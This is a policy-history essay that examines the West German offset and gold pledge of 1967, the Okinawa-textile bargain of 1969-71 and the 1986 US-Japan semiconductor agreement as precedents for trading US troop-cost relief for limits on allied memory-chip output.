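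Johnson's advisers disagreed about how to respond. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to insist that West Germany pay in full by buying weapons. Francis Bator, a White House adviser, argued against this in an August memorandum to the president, *Briefing Memorandum From the President's Deputy Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Unqualified support for Erhard had fallen from 44 percent in April to 30 percent in July, and he could not raise the defence budget enough to renew the agreement. If Washington made a threat to withdraw troops, it would "have to carry it out or back down". Cuts might bring down Erhard and would suggest that the Americans cared more about money than about Europe's safety.

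Bator proposed giving the Germans more ways to pay, including long-term "offset-bonds" that they might finance outside their budget. The two countries agreed to something close to this the following year.

Johnson sided with McNamara. When Erhard visited Washington in late September, Johnson demanded that he fulfil the existing agreement at once, in language that Schmidt describes as bordering on insult. Bonn found the money through a supplementary budget. Erhard's coalition broke up a month later in a dispute over how to close a budget deficit that the weapons bill had contributed to.

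Some Americans blamed Erhard's failure on weakness. The US diplomat Hillenbrand (1985) called him "not a particularly clever or forceful politician" in an oral history interview, *Martin Hillenbrand ca. 1985*. Schmidt doubts that a tougher chancellor would have done better, because Washington had rejected every alternative to weapons purchases that Bonn proposed. Before Erhard fell, his government had also made clear that it would not sign another such agreement. His successor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, benefited from that refusal and from American alarm at Erhard's fall.

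### Three-way talks with Britain

Britain had a similar problem and was closer to withdrawing troops. In the summer of 1966 it threatened to pull some of its forces out of West Germany unless Bonn covered their foreign-exchange costs. Washington feared that a British withdrawal would lead to wider ones and increase pressure in Congress to bring American troops home.

In August Johnson proposed that the three countries' foreign, defence and finance ministers meet. Erhard (1966), in *Letter From Chancellor Erhard to President Johnson*, agreed that the matter was important but said such a conference would need thorough preparation. The resulting talks covered strategy as well as money. Zimmermann, in *The Trilateral Negotiations of 1966-1967*, argues that the survival of both NATO and the dollar's link to gold was at stake.

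The US negotiator, John McCloy, persuaded Britain to delay any withdrawal for six months, according to the Office of the Historian's *Introduction* to the published documents. But Germany was still unwilling to cover all the costs when the talks paused for the end of the year. Strauss, now finance minister, ruled out any further burden on the budget.

The Bundesbank could help offset troop costs without drawing on the federal budget because it could use its own reserves. In October 1966 it had refused to lend them for this purpose, but by late December, after Kiesinger took office, the bank's president, Karl Blessing, was signalling that he could help without further weapons purchases. Reserves rose by 1.2 billion marks that December, compared with 90 million a year earlier.

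US Treasury officials had wanted a pledge like this for months. In October one of them, George Willis, had proposed asking Germany to give up some of its freedom in monetary policy, including the right to convert its dollars into gold. Japan and Canada had already agreed not to convert theirs.

### The Blessing letter

Blessing had an informal understanding in mind, but the US treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, insisted on a written statement. On 30 March 1967 Blessing wrote to William McChesney Martin, chairman of the US Federal Reserve (Blessing 1967). He began with the American worry that spending on troops in Germany was costing the United States gold. He answered that troop spending and German arms purchases were only two of the factors affecting the balance of payments, and that German reserves had barely changed in recent years.

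He then pointed out that the Bundesbank had not been using its surplus dollars to buy gold from the US Treasury. Its gold holdings had grown mainly through the International Monetary Fund and a pool run by the central banks. The bank had held back to support monetary cooperation and avoid disturbing the markets, and he assured Martin that it would continue to do so.

The letter contained no end date, no figure for the dollars it covered, and no request for a commitment on US troop numbers. Kiesinger confirmed the policy in a letter to Johnson on 4 April.

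The Bundesbank also agreed to put $500 million of its reserves into four-and-a-half-year US Treasury bonds. It could sell them early if it ran short of foreign currency. Washington would count the bonds towards the offset only if the Bundesbank promised not to convert dollars into gold. When the talks ended that spring, West Germany no longer had to match US troop spending with weapons purchases. The agreement averted dramatic cuts in American and British forces, though the Office of the Historian notes that it hurt US economic interests somewhat.

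### Why Washington wanted the promise

The bonds were a weaker form of compensation than weapons orders because Washington would have to repay them with interest, and Congress later criticised them for that reason. The promise on gold made them acceptable because it reduced the danger that had led Washington to seek offset. As long as the Bundesbank kept its dollars, American troops could spend more in Germany without the United States losing gold.

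Washington also hoped that other European governments would follow Germany's example. Willis wrote that with the proposal, Washington would be asking Germany "to choose between us (and a kind of Dollar Area) and France". Fowler's Treasury valued the promise enough to offer, in addition to relief, to pay the difference between Britain's troop costs and what Germany was willing to give Britain.

*Gold, Dollars, and Power*, by the historian Francis Gavin, helps explain why officials bargained over monetary policy in talks about soldiers. Gavin argues that Bretton Woods was highly political and needed constant intervention to keep working, according to UNC Press' *How four U.S. administrations struggled with the legacy of Bretton Woods*. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Gold, Dollars, and Power* adds that, in his account, worries about gold conflicted with the larger aims of US foreign policy.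 In 1966 that conflict nearly led Washington to withdraw troops it wanted to keep in Europe.

The promise did not win wider German support on monetary questions. Deming (1967) complained to McCloy in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of the Treasury for Monetary Affairs (Deming)* that, within weeks of the promise, the West German government had moved closer to the French position on creating new international reserves, despite heavy American lobbying.

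### What it cost Germany

Historians disagree about how much the Bundesbank gave up. Zimmermann argues that it lost an important part of its monetary autonomy. Schmidt replies that the letter described what the Bundesbank was already doing. Erhard and Blessing had agreed in 1963 not to convert Germany's growing dollar reserves. The Bundesbank rejected using gold to discipline Washington both before and after the letter, and a run on the dollar would have hurt Germany too.

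Blessing later regretted the promise. In a 1971 interview, quoted in the Bundesbank's *From our archive*, he said he felt "personally culpable" and should have converted the dollars, but had feared an American withdrawal. Schmidt thinks the monetary crisis of 1971 influenced his memory of the promise. The text of the letter and the 1963 agreement support her reading, but putting an existing policy in writing still makes it harder for a central bank to change, and Blessing evidently felt bound.

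The financial cost was small at first. Gold pays no interest, and its official price stayed at $35 an ounce until December 1971, when it rose by 8.6 percent to $38. A four-and-a-half-year bond paying only 2 percent a year would have earned slightly more. The loss came later, because the $500 million that went into bonds could have bought 14.3 million ounces of gold at $35, worth more than $2.1 billion at the average market price in 1974. The Bundesbank could not have counted on such a gain for all its dollars, though, because a rush to convert them would probably have made Washington stop selling gold sooner.

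### Two years of relief

The Bundesbank's promise lasted until 15 August 1971, when President Nixon stopped converting foreign central banks' dollars into gold. But the relief it gave Germany had ended by the autumn of 1968, when US negotiators were again asking Germany to cover the full cost, partly through weapons purchases, even though the Bundesbank was still keeping its promise.

The next agreement, signed on 9 July 1969, covered 80 percent of US troop spending over two years and brought back large weapons purchases. Bonn also left 1.2 billion marks in existing arms accounts without collecting interest, and lent Washington money for ten years at 3.5 percent. Bonn made this generous offer partly to head off a demand that it pay stationing costs directly. Strauss complained that "we cannot go through this annual agony of offset negotiations much longer".

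Offset agreements continued even after Nixon ended the conversion of dollars into gold. Washington and Bonn signed another four months later, on 10 December 1971. The Office of the Historian's *Volume Summary* links these agreements to continuing worries about the balance of payments and to the Mansfield amendment, a congressional proposal for large cuts in US forces in Europe. American officials were still negotiating over offset with Germany and with NATO as a whole in 1973, according to the Office of the Historian's *Federal Republic of Germany, 1973–1976*.

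By then the major currencies were floating, so the Bundesbank no longer had to buy dollars to defend a fixed rate. In July 1976 President Ford and the West German chancellor agreed that offset agreements were no longer relevant. West Germany had negotiated over them for fifteen years, and its promise on gold had freed it from the demand for weapons purchases for about two of those years.

### How far a chip limit resembles it

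The 1967 agreement shows that Washington can accept restraint instead of payment when it values the restraint more and the host finds it less of a burden. Any successful linkage must meet both conditions. Bonn's budget could bear no more, but the Bundesbank had ample reserves. Fear of losing American troops also made the pledge easier to give, and many Japanese officials have a similar fear today.

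A chip limit would be much harder to deliver than the Bundesbank's promise. The Bundesbank could keep its promise without a vote in parliament, the consent of any company or the closure of any factory, and it went on earning interest on its dollars. Seoul would need Samsung and SK hynix to forgo sales, and Tokyo would need the same from its equipment makers. Those companies would lose revenue immediately.

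The gold pledge also needed no inspectors. Only the US Treasury could exchange the Bundesbank's dollars for gold at the official price, so Washington would have known of a breach at once. The Bundesbank could also have reversed its decision the next day by asking for gold, whereas a memory-chip maker that had dismissed staff or cancelled a new plant could not recover its lost output so quickly.

West Germany's pledge on gold also addressed a problem the troops had created, because it reduced the risk that their spending would drain American gold reserves. Washington therefore had less need of the weapons purchases it was giving up. A limit on memory chips, by contrast, would not reduce the cost of American bases in South Korea.

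## Okinawa and textiles, 1969 to 1971: export limits asked in return for territory

In November 1969 President Nixon agreed to return Okinawa to Japan, and Prime Minister Eisaku Sato secretly promised him a limit on Japanese textile exports. The two matters were as unrelated as troop costs and memory chips are today. Japan got Okinawa back on schedule in May 1972. Nixon waited almost two years for the textile limit, and got it only by threatening to impose quotas himself.

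### What each leader needed

The United States had governed Okinawa since 1945. Sato had staked his premiership on recovering it, and Washington had its own reasons to return it. In 1968 Okinawans elected a chief executive who demanded immediate and unconditional return, and from June 1970 Japan would be free to end the security treaty. *The Precarious Linkage between Trade and Security* (Toyoda and Gabe, 2019), a study based on declassified files, describes the policy Nixon approved in May 1969. He would return the islands if US forces kept the freest possible use of their bases, and would remove the nuclear weapons there if he could bring them back in an emergency.

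Nixon needed the textile limit for votes. During the 1968 campaign he promised to extend an international agreement on cotton to "all other textile articles involving wool, man-made fibers and blends", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Destler, Fukui and Sato's *The Textile Wrangle* (1979), a leading history of the dispute, traces the promise to a meeting that June with Strom Thurmond, a South Carolina senator who could deliver southern delegates. Ishii's *The Second Japan–US Textile Dispute, 1969–1971* (2009), which draws on Nixon's papers, adds that school desegregation mattered more than textiles in their bargain.

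The economic stakes were small. Japan sold the United States about $500 million of textiles a year, and its manufacturers put their share of the US market for man-made fibre products at about 1.5 percent. Paul McCracken, Nixon's chief economic adviser, told him that opening Japan's markets mattered far more. But about 2.4 million Americans worked in textiles and clothing, many of them in the southern states that Nixon wanted to win again in 1972.

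### Two papers and a handshake

Sato negotiated with Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, through a private envoy, the academic Kei Wakaizumi. On 30 September 1969 Kissinger gave Wakaizumi two papers, one on textiles and one on nuclear weapons. In the textile paper, the United States asked Japan to limit all its wool and man-made fibre exports for five years. Man-made fibre exports could grow by 5 percent a year from their fiscal 1969 level, and wool exports by 1 percent. In mid-November Wakaizumi told Kissinger by telephone that Sato accepted the figures in principle, though Ishii thinks the transcripts leave it unclear how much of the detail Sato had agreed to.

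The leaders settled the Okinawa question in Washington on 19 November and discussed textiles the next day. The public communiqué, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (1969), said the return would respect Japan's policy against nuclear weapons. A secret *Agreed Minute to Joint Communique* (1969) said the United States would need to bring such weapons back "in time of great emergency".

Nixon also had a script for the textile discussion, set out in the U.S. State Department's *Briefing Paper Prepared for President Nixon*. Sato was to propose the export limits and hold himself "personally responsible" for a full agreement by the end of the year. Neither government would publicly link textiles to Okinawa.

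The American and Japanese records differ on what Sato said next. In the American one, he vows to work for the agreement Nixon wants and says "Please trust me", and Nixon replies "Good enough". In the Japanese one, he asks Nixon to trust that he will do his best. Ishii suspects that the Japanese Foreign Ministry softened the wording. He also finds that Sato objected during the talks to limits covering every product, which the American paper required. Nixon still believed he had a deal, and Time magazine reported that he understood the limit to be what Japan was giving in return for Okinawa.

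The communiqué did not mention textiles. In a letter of 25 November, a British diplomat reported that the Japanese were relieved by the omission (FCO file *Long-term policy on International trade in textiles*, 1969).

### Why Sato could not deliver

Sato hid the promise from the people who would have to carry it out, including his ambassador in Washington and both of his trade ministers in this period, Masayoshi Ohira and then Kiichi Miyazawa. When American negotiators in Geneva put forward the terms they thought he had accepted, Japanese officials rejected them. Sato meanwhile won a large majority in the December election because of the agreement to return Okinawa. Toyoda and Gabe think he feared that voters would accuse him of trading away the textile industry for the islands.

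Japan's textile industry had already organised against new limits. It had restrained its cotton exports since 1956 while Hong Kong, India and others increased theirs, and it believed Washington had given it no credit. Man-made fibres were its best hope of growth. In May 1969 the lower house of parliament had voted unanimously against further restraint, and the trade ministry wanted Washington to prove that imports were doing harm before it would discuss new limits. Rumours of a secret deal made the manufacturers less willing to compromise.

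The government had the legal power to restrict exports, but Miyazawa refused to use it because he believed the state should coerce companies only when the public interest made it unavoidable. Before he flew to Washington in June 1970, he asked Sato whether a written promise existed, and Sato said it did not. Maurice Stans, the US commerce secretary, then offered to show him the paper, but Miyazawa refused to look at it. Miyazawa had come to offer one year of limits on products that might be hurting American firms. The talks failed, and Stans told Congress that the administration would reluctantly support quotas set by law.

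That October Sato apologised to Nixon in person and promised a settlement before the US midterm elections in November. Another round of talks failed in December. William Rogers, the secretary of state, had by then become worried about the alliance, and warned in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* that the dispute was weakening relations with Japan and "affecting the stability of the Sato Government".

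### The industry's own plan

On 8 March 1971 the Japan Textile Federation announced that it would limit exports for three years from July, without any agreement between the governments. Total shipments to the United States could rise by 5 percent in the first year and 6 percent in each of the next two, according to Time's *Japan, Inc*. Wilbur Mills, a Democrat who chaired the House committee responsible for trade, had encouraged the plan through a lobbyist for the Japanese industry. The Japanese government welcomed the plan and declared talks between the governments unnecessary, but Nixon rejected it three days later.

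The federation's growth rates were close to the 5 percent a year he had asked for. From the same starting level, his rate would let exports of man-made fibres grow by 15.8 percent over three years, and the federation's rates would allow 18 percent. The starting level mattered more, because White House officials expected US imports of man-made fibre products from Japan to rise by about 82 percent in 1971 alone. Moving the base year forward by one year could therefore have changed the limit more than the difference in growth rates. The base year would also matter more than the growth rate in a chip limit, because sales of AI chips are growing so quickly.

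The federation's plan also capped only total exports, so its members could have shifted to whichever products sold best. Washington wanted ceilings on individual products, which would have hurt Japanese firms that made only one or two.

Some of Nixon's staff still thought he should accept the plan. Kissinger's economic aide, Fred Bergsten, called it a godsend because it weakened the case for quotas in Congress. But Nixon saw Mills as a possible opponent in 1972 and wanted a government agreement he could take credit for, so a limit that came from Mills and the Japanese manufacturers was worth little to him, whatever its effect on imports. The White House aide Peter Peterson wrote in a memoir that the US industry had promised $2 million for the 1972 campaign if Nixon got Japan to limit its exports (cited in Ishii 2010, *The Second Japan–US Textile Dispute*, part 2).

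### Using Okinawa as a threat

American officials now looked for ways to punish Japan for breaking its promise. A White House budget office paper, which Ishii dates to about March 1971, lists as options delaying Okinawa's return and withdrawing US troops from Japan sooner. It also lists ways Japan could retaliate, including exchanging its $1.7 billion in dollar reserves for American gold, a step West Germany's central bank had promised not to take.

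The Senate could also block the return of Okinawa. Nixon had decided to submit it as a treaty, which 34 senators could defeat, and Time pointed out that members from textile states might try.

In June 1971, two weeks before the Okinawa agreement was due to be signed, Nixon's textile envoy David Kennedy urged him to postpone the signing until Japan gave way on textiles. Kissinger dismissed the idea as too extreme. Kennedy then proposed keeping the Senkaku Islands, which Taiwan also claimed, out of the territory handed back. He was also negotiating with Taiwan, and thought this would win it over and shock Japan. Nixon was angry with Sato and willing to press Japan hard on trade, but on 7 June he decided that it was too late to go back on Okinawa. The two countries signed the agreement ten days later.

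Kennedy also tried a favour, hoping that Takeo Fukuda, the finance minister, would help on textiles in return. Tokyo wanted US patrol aircraft to leave Naha airport, and Washington agreed that Japan could pay for the move, about $20 million, out of money it had already promised for bases. According to Toyoda and Gabe, the favour did nothing to advance the textile talks. Washington did get a looser reading of the status of forces agreement, which let it spend $65 million of Japanese money on bases throughout Japan seven years before regular host-nation support began.

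### The deadline of 15 October

On 15 August 1971, the day he ended the dollar's link to gold, Nixon announced a 10 percent surcharge on imports. His officials also signaled that he might use the Trading with the Enemy Act, an emergency law from 1917, to impose textile quotas on his own.

US officials were less sure of their legal authority to impose quotas than their threat suggested. Importers might sue, and a 1956 farm law allowed quotas only once other countries had joined an agreement covering a significant part of world trade. The attorney general favoured using the national security clause of a 1962 trade law until Peterson asked him whether women's underwear was vital to national security. Japanese politicians and business leaders still took the threat seriously.

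In September Kennedy told Fukuda, now foreign minister, and the new trade minister, Kakuei Tanaka, that they had until 15 October. Nixon repeated the date to Fukuda after a dinner at the White House. When Fukuda asked what would happen then, Nixon replied that he could not say, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Kennedy's aide Anthony Jurich was blunter in Tokyo, saying that the United States would accept a smaller rise in the yen if Japan agreed, but would otherwise impose textile quotas and restrict other goods, such as cars and colour televisions.

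The trade ministry had been defending one declining industry, but now Japan's largest exporters were at risk too. The ministry conceded, and Tanaka and Kennedy initialled an agreement on the evening of the deadline.

| | Length | What it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| US demand, September 1969 | 5 years | All wool and man-made fibre products |
| Miyazawa's offer, June 1970 | 1 year | Products that might be hurting US firms |
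| Japanese industry's plan, March 1971 | 3 years | Total shipments only |
| Agreement, October 1971 | 3 years | Some products individually, and others if shipments passed a set level |

Washington accepted three years of limits instead of the five it had wanted, and Japan agreed to limit exports of nearly all the textiles in dispute. Tokyo enforced the limits through the export controls that Miyazawa had refused to use.

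### What Tokyo paid its manufacturers

Tanaka offered the textile industry more than 200 billion yen, about $600 million. The government would buy surplus machinery and provide cheap loans to firms that changed their line of business. The package was larger than a year's textile sales to the United States and larger than the $395 million that Toyoda and Gabe calculate Japan agreed to pay Washington for Okinawa. Tokyo's official figure was $320 million until an investigation in 2010 led the finance minister to say the real amount was much greater, The Japan Times reported. Some of the textile money was lent, so the final cost to the budget would have been lower than $600 million.

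The federation opposed the agreement anyway. Its president later said that only Tanaka could have found so much money.

In the following years Japanese firms did not fill their quotas, because cheaper producers elsewhere in Asia were taking their customers. By 1974 the two governments had agreed to restrict fewer products. The limit therefore cost the industry less than it had feared, but nobody knew that in 1971, when Tanaka had to compensate it.

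### South Korea, Taiwan and American troops

Washington wanted similar limits from South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, which together supplied 28 percent of US imports of wool and man-made fibre textiles in 1970. South Korea was the hardest to persuade. Textiles made up roughly 30 percent of its exports to the United States and were growing by 44 percent a year. The White House wanted to cut that growth rate to between 5 and 10 percent, and knew it had to offer something substantial in return.

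In March 1971 a senior Pentagon official drew up a list of what it might offer or threaten, which Ishii found in Nixon's papers. The United States was then reducing its force in South Korea from about 63,000 to 43,000. The list's main suggestion for Seoul was a promise of no further cuts for several years. Others were:

- speeding up or cutting back the military aid promised to make up for the withdrawal;
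- ending the US payments, about $244 million a year, that supported South Korean troops fighting in Vietnam;
- raising or lowering the Pentagon's purchases in South Korea, worth $325 million a year.

For Taiwan, the list proposed assurances about the 9,000 US troops there and extra military aid, possibly including fighter aircraft and submarines. It identified almost no military leverage over Hong Kong.

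This came close to trading US troops for export limits. In its own list, the Pentagon cautioned that a promise to Seoul would make it harder for Washington to withdraw more soldiers later, and that a threat to cut aid would make allies doubt Washington's word. The Defense Department had the military items removed before the talks ended. Peterson told Nixon in July that American textile executives resented this because they thought military concerns were getting in the way of the country's economic interests.

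Taiwan provisionally accepted five years of limits in June. South Korea refused to sign before Japan did. In early October Kennedy, Kissinger and Peterson decided that once two of the four Asian exporters had agreed, they would use the 1956 law to impose quotas on the rest. Taiwan and Hong Kong signed shortly before Japan, and South Korea followed. The four supplied only about 60 percent of US textile imports, so Washington still had to negotiate with other exporters.

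### Did Japan sell thread to buy back rope?

Japanese critics said that Sato had "sold thread to buy rope", a pun on *nawa*, which means rope and is also the end of the name Okinawa. They were right that he had secretly promised to limit textile exports. Kissinger had handed over the textile and nuclear papers together, and Sato evidently thought he needed to satisfy Washington on both. It is impossible to know whether Nixon would have refused to return the islands without the textile promise.

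Nixon's later conduct suggests he would not have kept Okinawa. He had approved the return for strategic reasons months before the two papers existed, and he went through with it after Sato had broken his word twice. Toyoda and Gabe conclude that the exchange never took place. Keeping Okinawa would have endangered the bases the United States most wanted to protect, so threatening to keep it made little sense. Threatening Japan's other exports was much less risky for Washington, and it worked within weeks. In return for Okinawa, Japan instead gave money, base rights and the secret promise on nuclear weapons.

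A concession on host-nation support would be easier to withdraw than one on territory. If Seoul or Tokyo broke a promise to limit chip output, Washington could ask for the money again. But it could also ask when they had kept their promise, as it did with West Germany in 1968.

### Binding the companies and paying them

Sato's promise failed because the industry had not agreed to it and the ministry responsible did not know about it. The secrecy that protected him in the 1969 election also prevented him from preparing either of them. A South Korean president who promised to limit memory output would face the same difficulty with Samsung and SK hynix. Washington could rely on the promise only if the companies had consented beforehand or the government had a law it was prepared to use against them.

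Tanaka succeeded partly because he could compensate the textile makers. An ally that limits chip output would probably have to compensate its chipmakers too, using money from the same treasury that cost-sharing relief was supposed to help. The relief would leave the government better off only if it exceeded the compensation. Japan's textile makers were already losing ground to cheaper rivals when they received compensation worth more than a year of their American sales. Memory makers with growing orders would have a stronger case for asking for more.

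## Chip limits that Japan and South Korea have accepted before

In the spring of 1987, Japan's trade ministry asked the country's chipmakers to hold memory production 32 percent below its level at the end of 1986. The ministry was trying to keep an agreement with the United States, which in return had suspended cases that were about to put heavy duties on Japanese chips. This episode is the closest precedent for an agreed limit on chip output, although troop costs were not part of the deal.

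The other chip limits imposed on Japanese and South Korean companies since 2022 restrict factories in China or sales of advanced chipmaking machines. Samsung can obey a ceiling on its Chinese plant and still make as many chips as it likes in South Korea.

### What Japan signed in 1986

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies dominated the market for DRAM, the working memory of computers and the type of chip now stacked to make HBM. During a worldwide slump, American chipmakers accused them of dumping, or selling abroad below a fair price. The standard account is *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* by Irwin (1996), an economist on the White House's economic staff during the dispute. In March 1986 the US Commerce Department announced preliminary duties averaging about 40 percent on the newer types of DRAM. The duties would almost certainly have become final that summer if the two governments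 had not settled. The House of Representatives also voted 408 to 5 for retaliation if Japan did not open its chip market.

Tokyo first offered a minimum price, or a limit on shipments, for the United States alone. The US industry refused, because Japanese companies would then have sold their cheap chips in other countries where American chipmakers also did business. The two governments settled just before midnight on 30 July and signed on 2 September. GATT's *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986) reproduces the text, which ran for five years. Its main terms were:

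- Washington would suspend its dumping cases against newer DRAM and one other kind of memory chip;
- Japan would stop its companies exporting to the United States below a floor price, which the Commerce Department worked out for each company every quarter;
- Japan would monitor the prices of its exports to other countries "in order to prevent dumping";
- both governments would avoid policies that "stimulate inordinate increases in semiconductor production capacity".

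The last of these is the only mention of capacity, and it restrains governments rather than companies. Nothing in the text limits production.

A separate letter dealt with Japan's own market. In *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), Tokyo recognised the US industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20 percent of chip sales in Japan within five years, and considered that "this can be realized". Washington treated this as a promise, but Tokyo did not. Although the Financial Times had already printed part of the letter, it was still officially secret, so US officials could not cite it publicly to support their case. They had faced a similar problem with Sato's secret promise on textiles.

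### Cutting output by a third

The first floor prices, set in August 1986, were based on old production data. By late September the American price of a 256K DRAM, then a standard memory chip, had almost doubled. Chips stayed cheaper elsewhere, so traders bought them in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States. Irwin repeats an estimate that a car boot held about 25,000 chips, which would save a buyer more than $40,000 when each chip was $2 cheaper abroad.

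Japan's trade ministry could raise prices abroad only by reducing supply. It had no legal power to set production, so it surveyed manufacturers and large users, published a quarterly demand forecast, and told companies to produce roughly that amount. In February 1987 it asked them to cut first-quarter output to 23 percent below the level of the last quarter of 1986. For the second quarter it asked for a 32 percent cut. These figures come from a paper that Japan gave Washington in April 1987, quoted in GATT's *Japan* (1988). Irwin puts the February request at 10 percent, perhaps measuring from a different starting point.

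The ministry's power came mainly from export licences, which exporters already needed under a Cold War system for keeping technology from communist countries. In January 1987 the ministry began requiring a licence for shipments worth more than 50,000 yen, down from 1 million yen. Applications almost doubled, and some took several months. Japan maintained that the delays were administrative and that it had never refused a licence because of price. Companies could legally ignore the ministry's request to cut production, though filing false price reports was punishable by a fine or up to six months in prison.

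Some companies did ignore it. Irwin names the Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments, an American company, as one of the least cooperative. In March 1987 the CIA lured sales agents for Oki Electric into selling DRAM in Hong Kong below the floor price, and US officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators. A limit on output would be easier to check than a minimum price, because inspectors would have to watch a few large factories instead of every trader's sales.

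### The tariffs of April 1987

On 17 April, before it was clear whether the production cuts had worked, President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 percent on $300 million of Japanese goods, citing "Japan's inability to enforce" the agreement, according to a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987). His officials attributed $135 million of the total to dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress in Japan's own market. They chose to put the tariffs on computers, televisions and power tools partly to hurt the companies that made the chips.

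Those companies then followed the ministry's guidance more closely. According to Irwin, some officials there were privately pleased, since the tariffs had shown the companies what would happen if they disobeyed. Washington lifted $51 million of the tariffs in June. In November it judged that dumping had stopped and lifted the other $84 million, as announced in Reagan (1987), *Statement on Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade*. Washington could likewise lift a demand for troop money in stages, one year at a time, as an ally kept its chip output within the limit.

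The side letter took longer to fulfil. Foreign companies had 8.5 percent of the Japanese market just before the agreement and 13.4 percent in early 1991. That June, Japan let Washington put the 20 percent figure into the public text of a new agreement, and Washington removed the remaining $165 million of tariffs. The share reached 20.2 percent at the end of 1992, then fell to about 18 percent.

### Who paid for the cuts

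The price of a 256K DRAM rose 59 percent, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later, in a business where prices usually fell quickly. Irwin thinks the main cause was a boom in computer sales, but the production cuts made the shortage worse because they had also discouraged investment in new capacity. Chipmakers were already increasing output by December 1987, according to *Japanese rein in chip output*, a news report in the Papers Past archive of New Zealand newspapers. The cuts therefore lasted less than a year, but prices were still high a year after they ended.

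Japanese companies profited greatly from the 1986 agreement. Market analysts estimated that they made $1.2 billion in 1988 on a single type of DRAM. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, calculates that Japanese companies accounted for about 90 percent of production among the companies that benefited from the floor price. He adds that the floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese electronics companies could buy memory more cheaply than their foreign competitors. Irwin cites a rough estimate that American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign chipmakers gained $835 million, while American buyers lost $1.2 billion.

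Tokyo therefore did not have to compensate its chipmakers, as it had its textile makers in 1971, because customers paid the chipmakers higher prices. If a limit on HBM raised prices enough, it too might cost the Korean companies little or nothing. But most of the customers paying those prices would be American. In early 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a group to campaign against the agreement with Japan, and the 1991 version dropped the floor prices.

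### How South Korea gained

The Japanese companies' high profits attracted competitors. In the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars*, a report from 1992, the research firm Dataquest gave these shares of world DRAM sales:

| Share of world DRAM sales | 1987 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | nearly 80% | 57% |
| South Korea | 3% | nearly 19% |
| Everyone else | about 17% | about 24% |

South Korea gained about 16 percentage points of market share, equal to 70 percent of the 23 points Japan lost. By the mid-1990s its share was about 40 percent, level with Japan's. The world market was worth $7 billion in 1991, so the share Japan had lost was worth about $1.6 billion a year in sales. Japan's entire host-nation support budget that year was 177.6 billion yen, or roughly $1.3 billion.

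The agreement caused only part of this shift. Samsung was investing almost as much in chip production as it earned from selling chips, and the South Korean government was paying more than half the cost of a $360 million research programme. IBM wanted a competitor to Japan so much that it gave one of its engineers a two-month bonus when he left to join the Korean industry. Higher prices helped by letting the Korean companies make money while still learning. Irwin writes that the agreement "accelerated" their entry, and Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, says much the same about companies in South Korea and Taiwan.

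If South Korea limited HBM on its own, it would be in Japan's position. The American company Micron would gain first, as it did after 1986, when its sales grew sixfold in two years. Chinese memory makers would have a stronger reason to catch up, and the US government would presumably regard that as a failure. Other producers would need several years to take much of the market, so a short limit would be less dangerous for South Korea than a long one.

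### The trade ruling of 1988

European computer makers also had to pay more for memory, and the European Community complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed world trade. Singapore told the panel hearing the case that DRAM prices there had risen from $1.80 to $2.70. Japan replied that its requests to companies were not legally binding and that the companies had chosen to cut exports.

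The panel disagreed and ruled in March 1988 that Japan had broken the treaty's rule against restricting exports. It reasoned that a government request counts as a restriction if companies have good reason to comply and the scheme depends on government action. Both were true here. Companies knew that Japan had made a commitment to Washington and that the ministry could identify any company that broke it.

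Tokyo used the ruling to get out of its obligations. In the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*, a trade ministry official said Japan had told Washington that it could not continue any of its anti-dumping measures, but had told the Europeans that the panel objected only to the particular combination of measures. The official admitted that Japan was trying to gain room for manoeuvre. SUNS (1989), a trade news service, reported that in March 1989 Japan said it would abolish the committee that produced the supply forecasts and would collect export prices only after chips had shipped.

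The same export rule is now part of World Trade Organization law, and South Korea could not avoid it by calling a limit voluntary. It could invoke the treaty's national security exception, or it could limit production for all buyers, including domestic ones, which would be easier to defend than a limit on exports.

### Seoul's offer in 1993

South Korea later proposed a similar agreement. In 1992 Micron accused Korean companies of dumping DRAM, and that October the Commerce Department announced preliminary duties of 87 percent on Samsung and 52 percent on Goldstar. The following January the South Korean industry and government asked Washington to suspend the case. In exchange, they offered to monitor export prices, cut the tariff on imported chips and produce "demonstrable and measurable results" in buying American chips.

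Washington turned this down because Micron wrongly expected to do better from the duties. After the Korean companies supplied their cost figures, Samsung's duty fell to 0.7 percent and Goldstar's to 5 percent, while Hyundai's rose from 6 to 7.2 percent. Irwin criticises the Commerce Department for passing up lower Korean tariffs for the whole US industry in order to please one company.

Seoul was clearly willing to restrain its chip companies' pricing in return for relief from a US threat. But the threat was to those same companies, so they had a reason to want the deal that they would not have if the US offered relief on troop costs instead. The episode also shows that a single American chipmaker could block an agreement, though Micron might welcome a limit on its Korean competitors' output if it could keep expanding.

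### Subsidies with a ceiling on Chinese plants

Companies that take money under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to make chips in the United States must not materially expand their chipmaking capacity in China, or in certain other countries, for ten years (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final National Security Guardrails for CHIPS for America*). The rules issued in September 2023 define a material expansion as an increase of more than 5 percent in a factory's capacity that comes from adding cleanroom or other physical space (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). Companies must also report significant expansion plans in advance, even those they believe the rules allow (Federal Register, 2023). The section of the law that sets the limit is called the "Expansion Clawback" because Washington can take back its money from a company that exceeds it.

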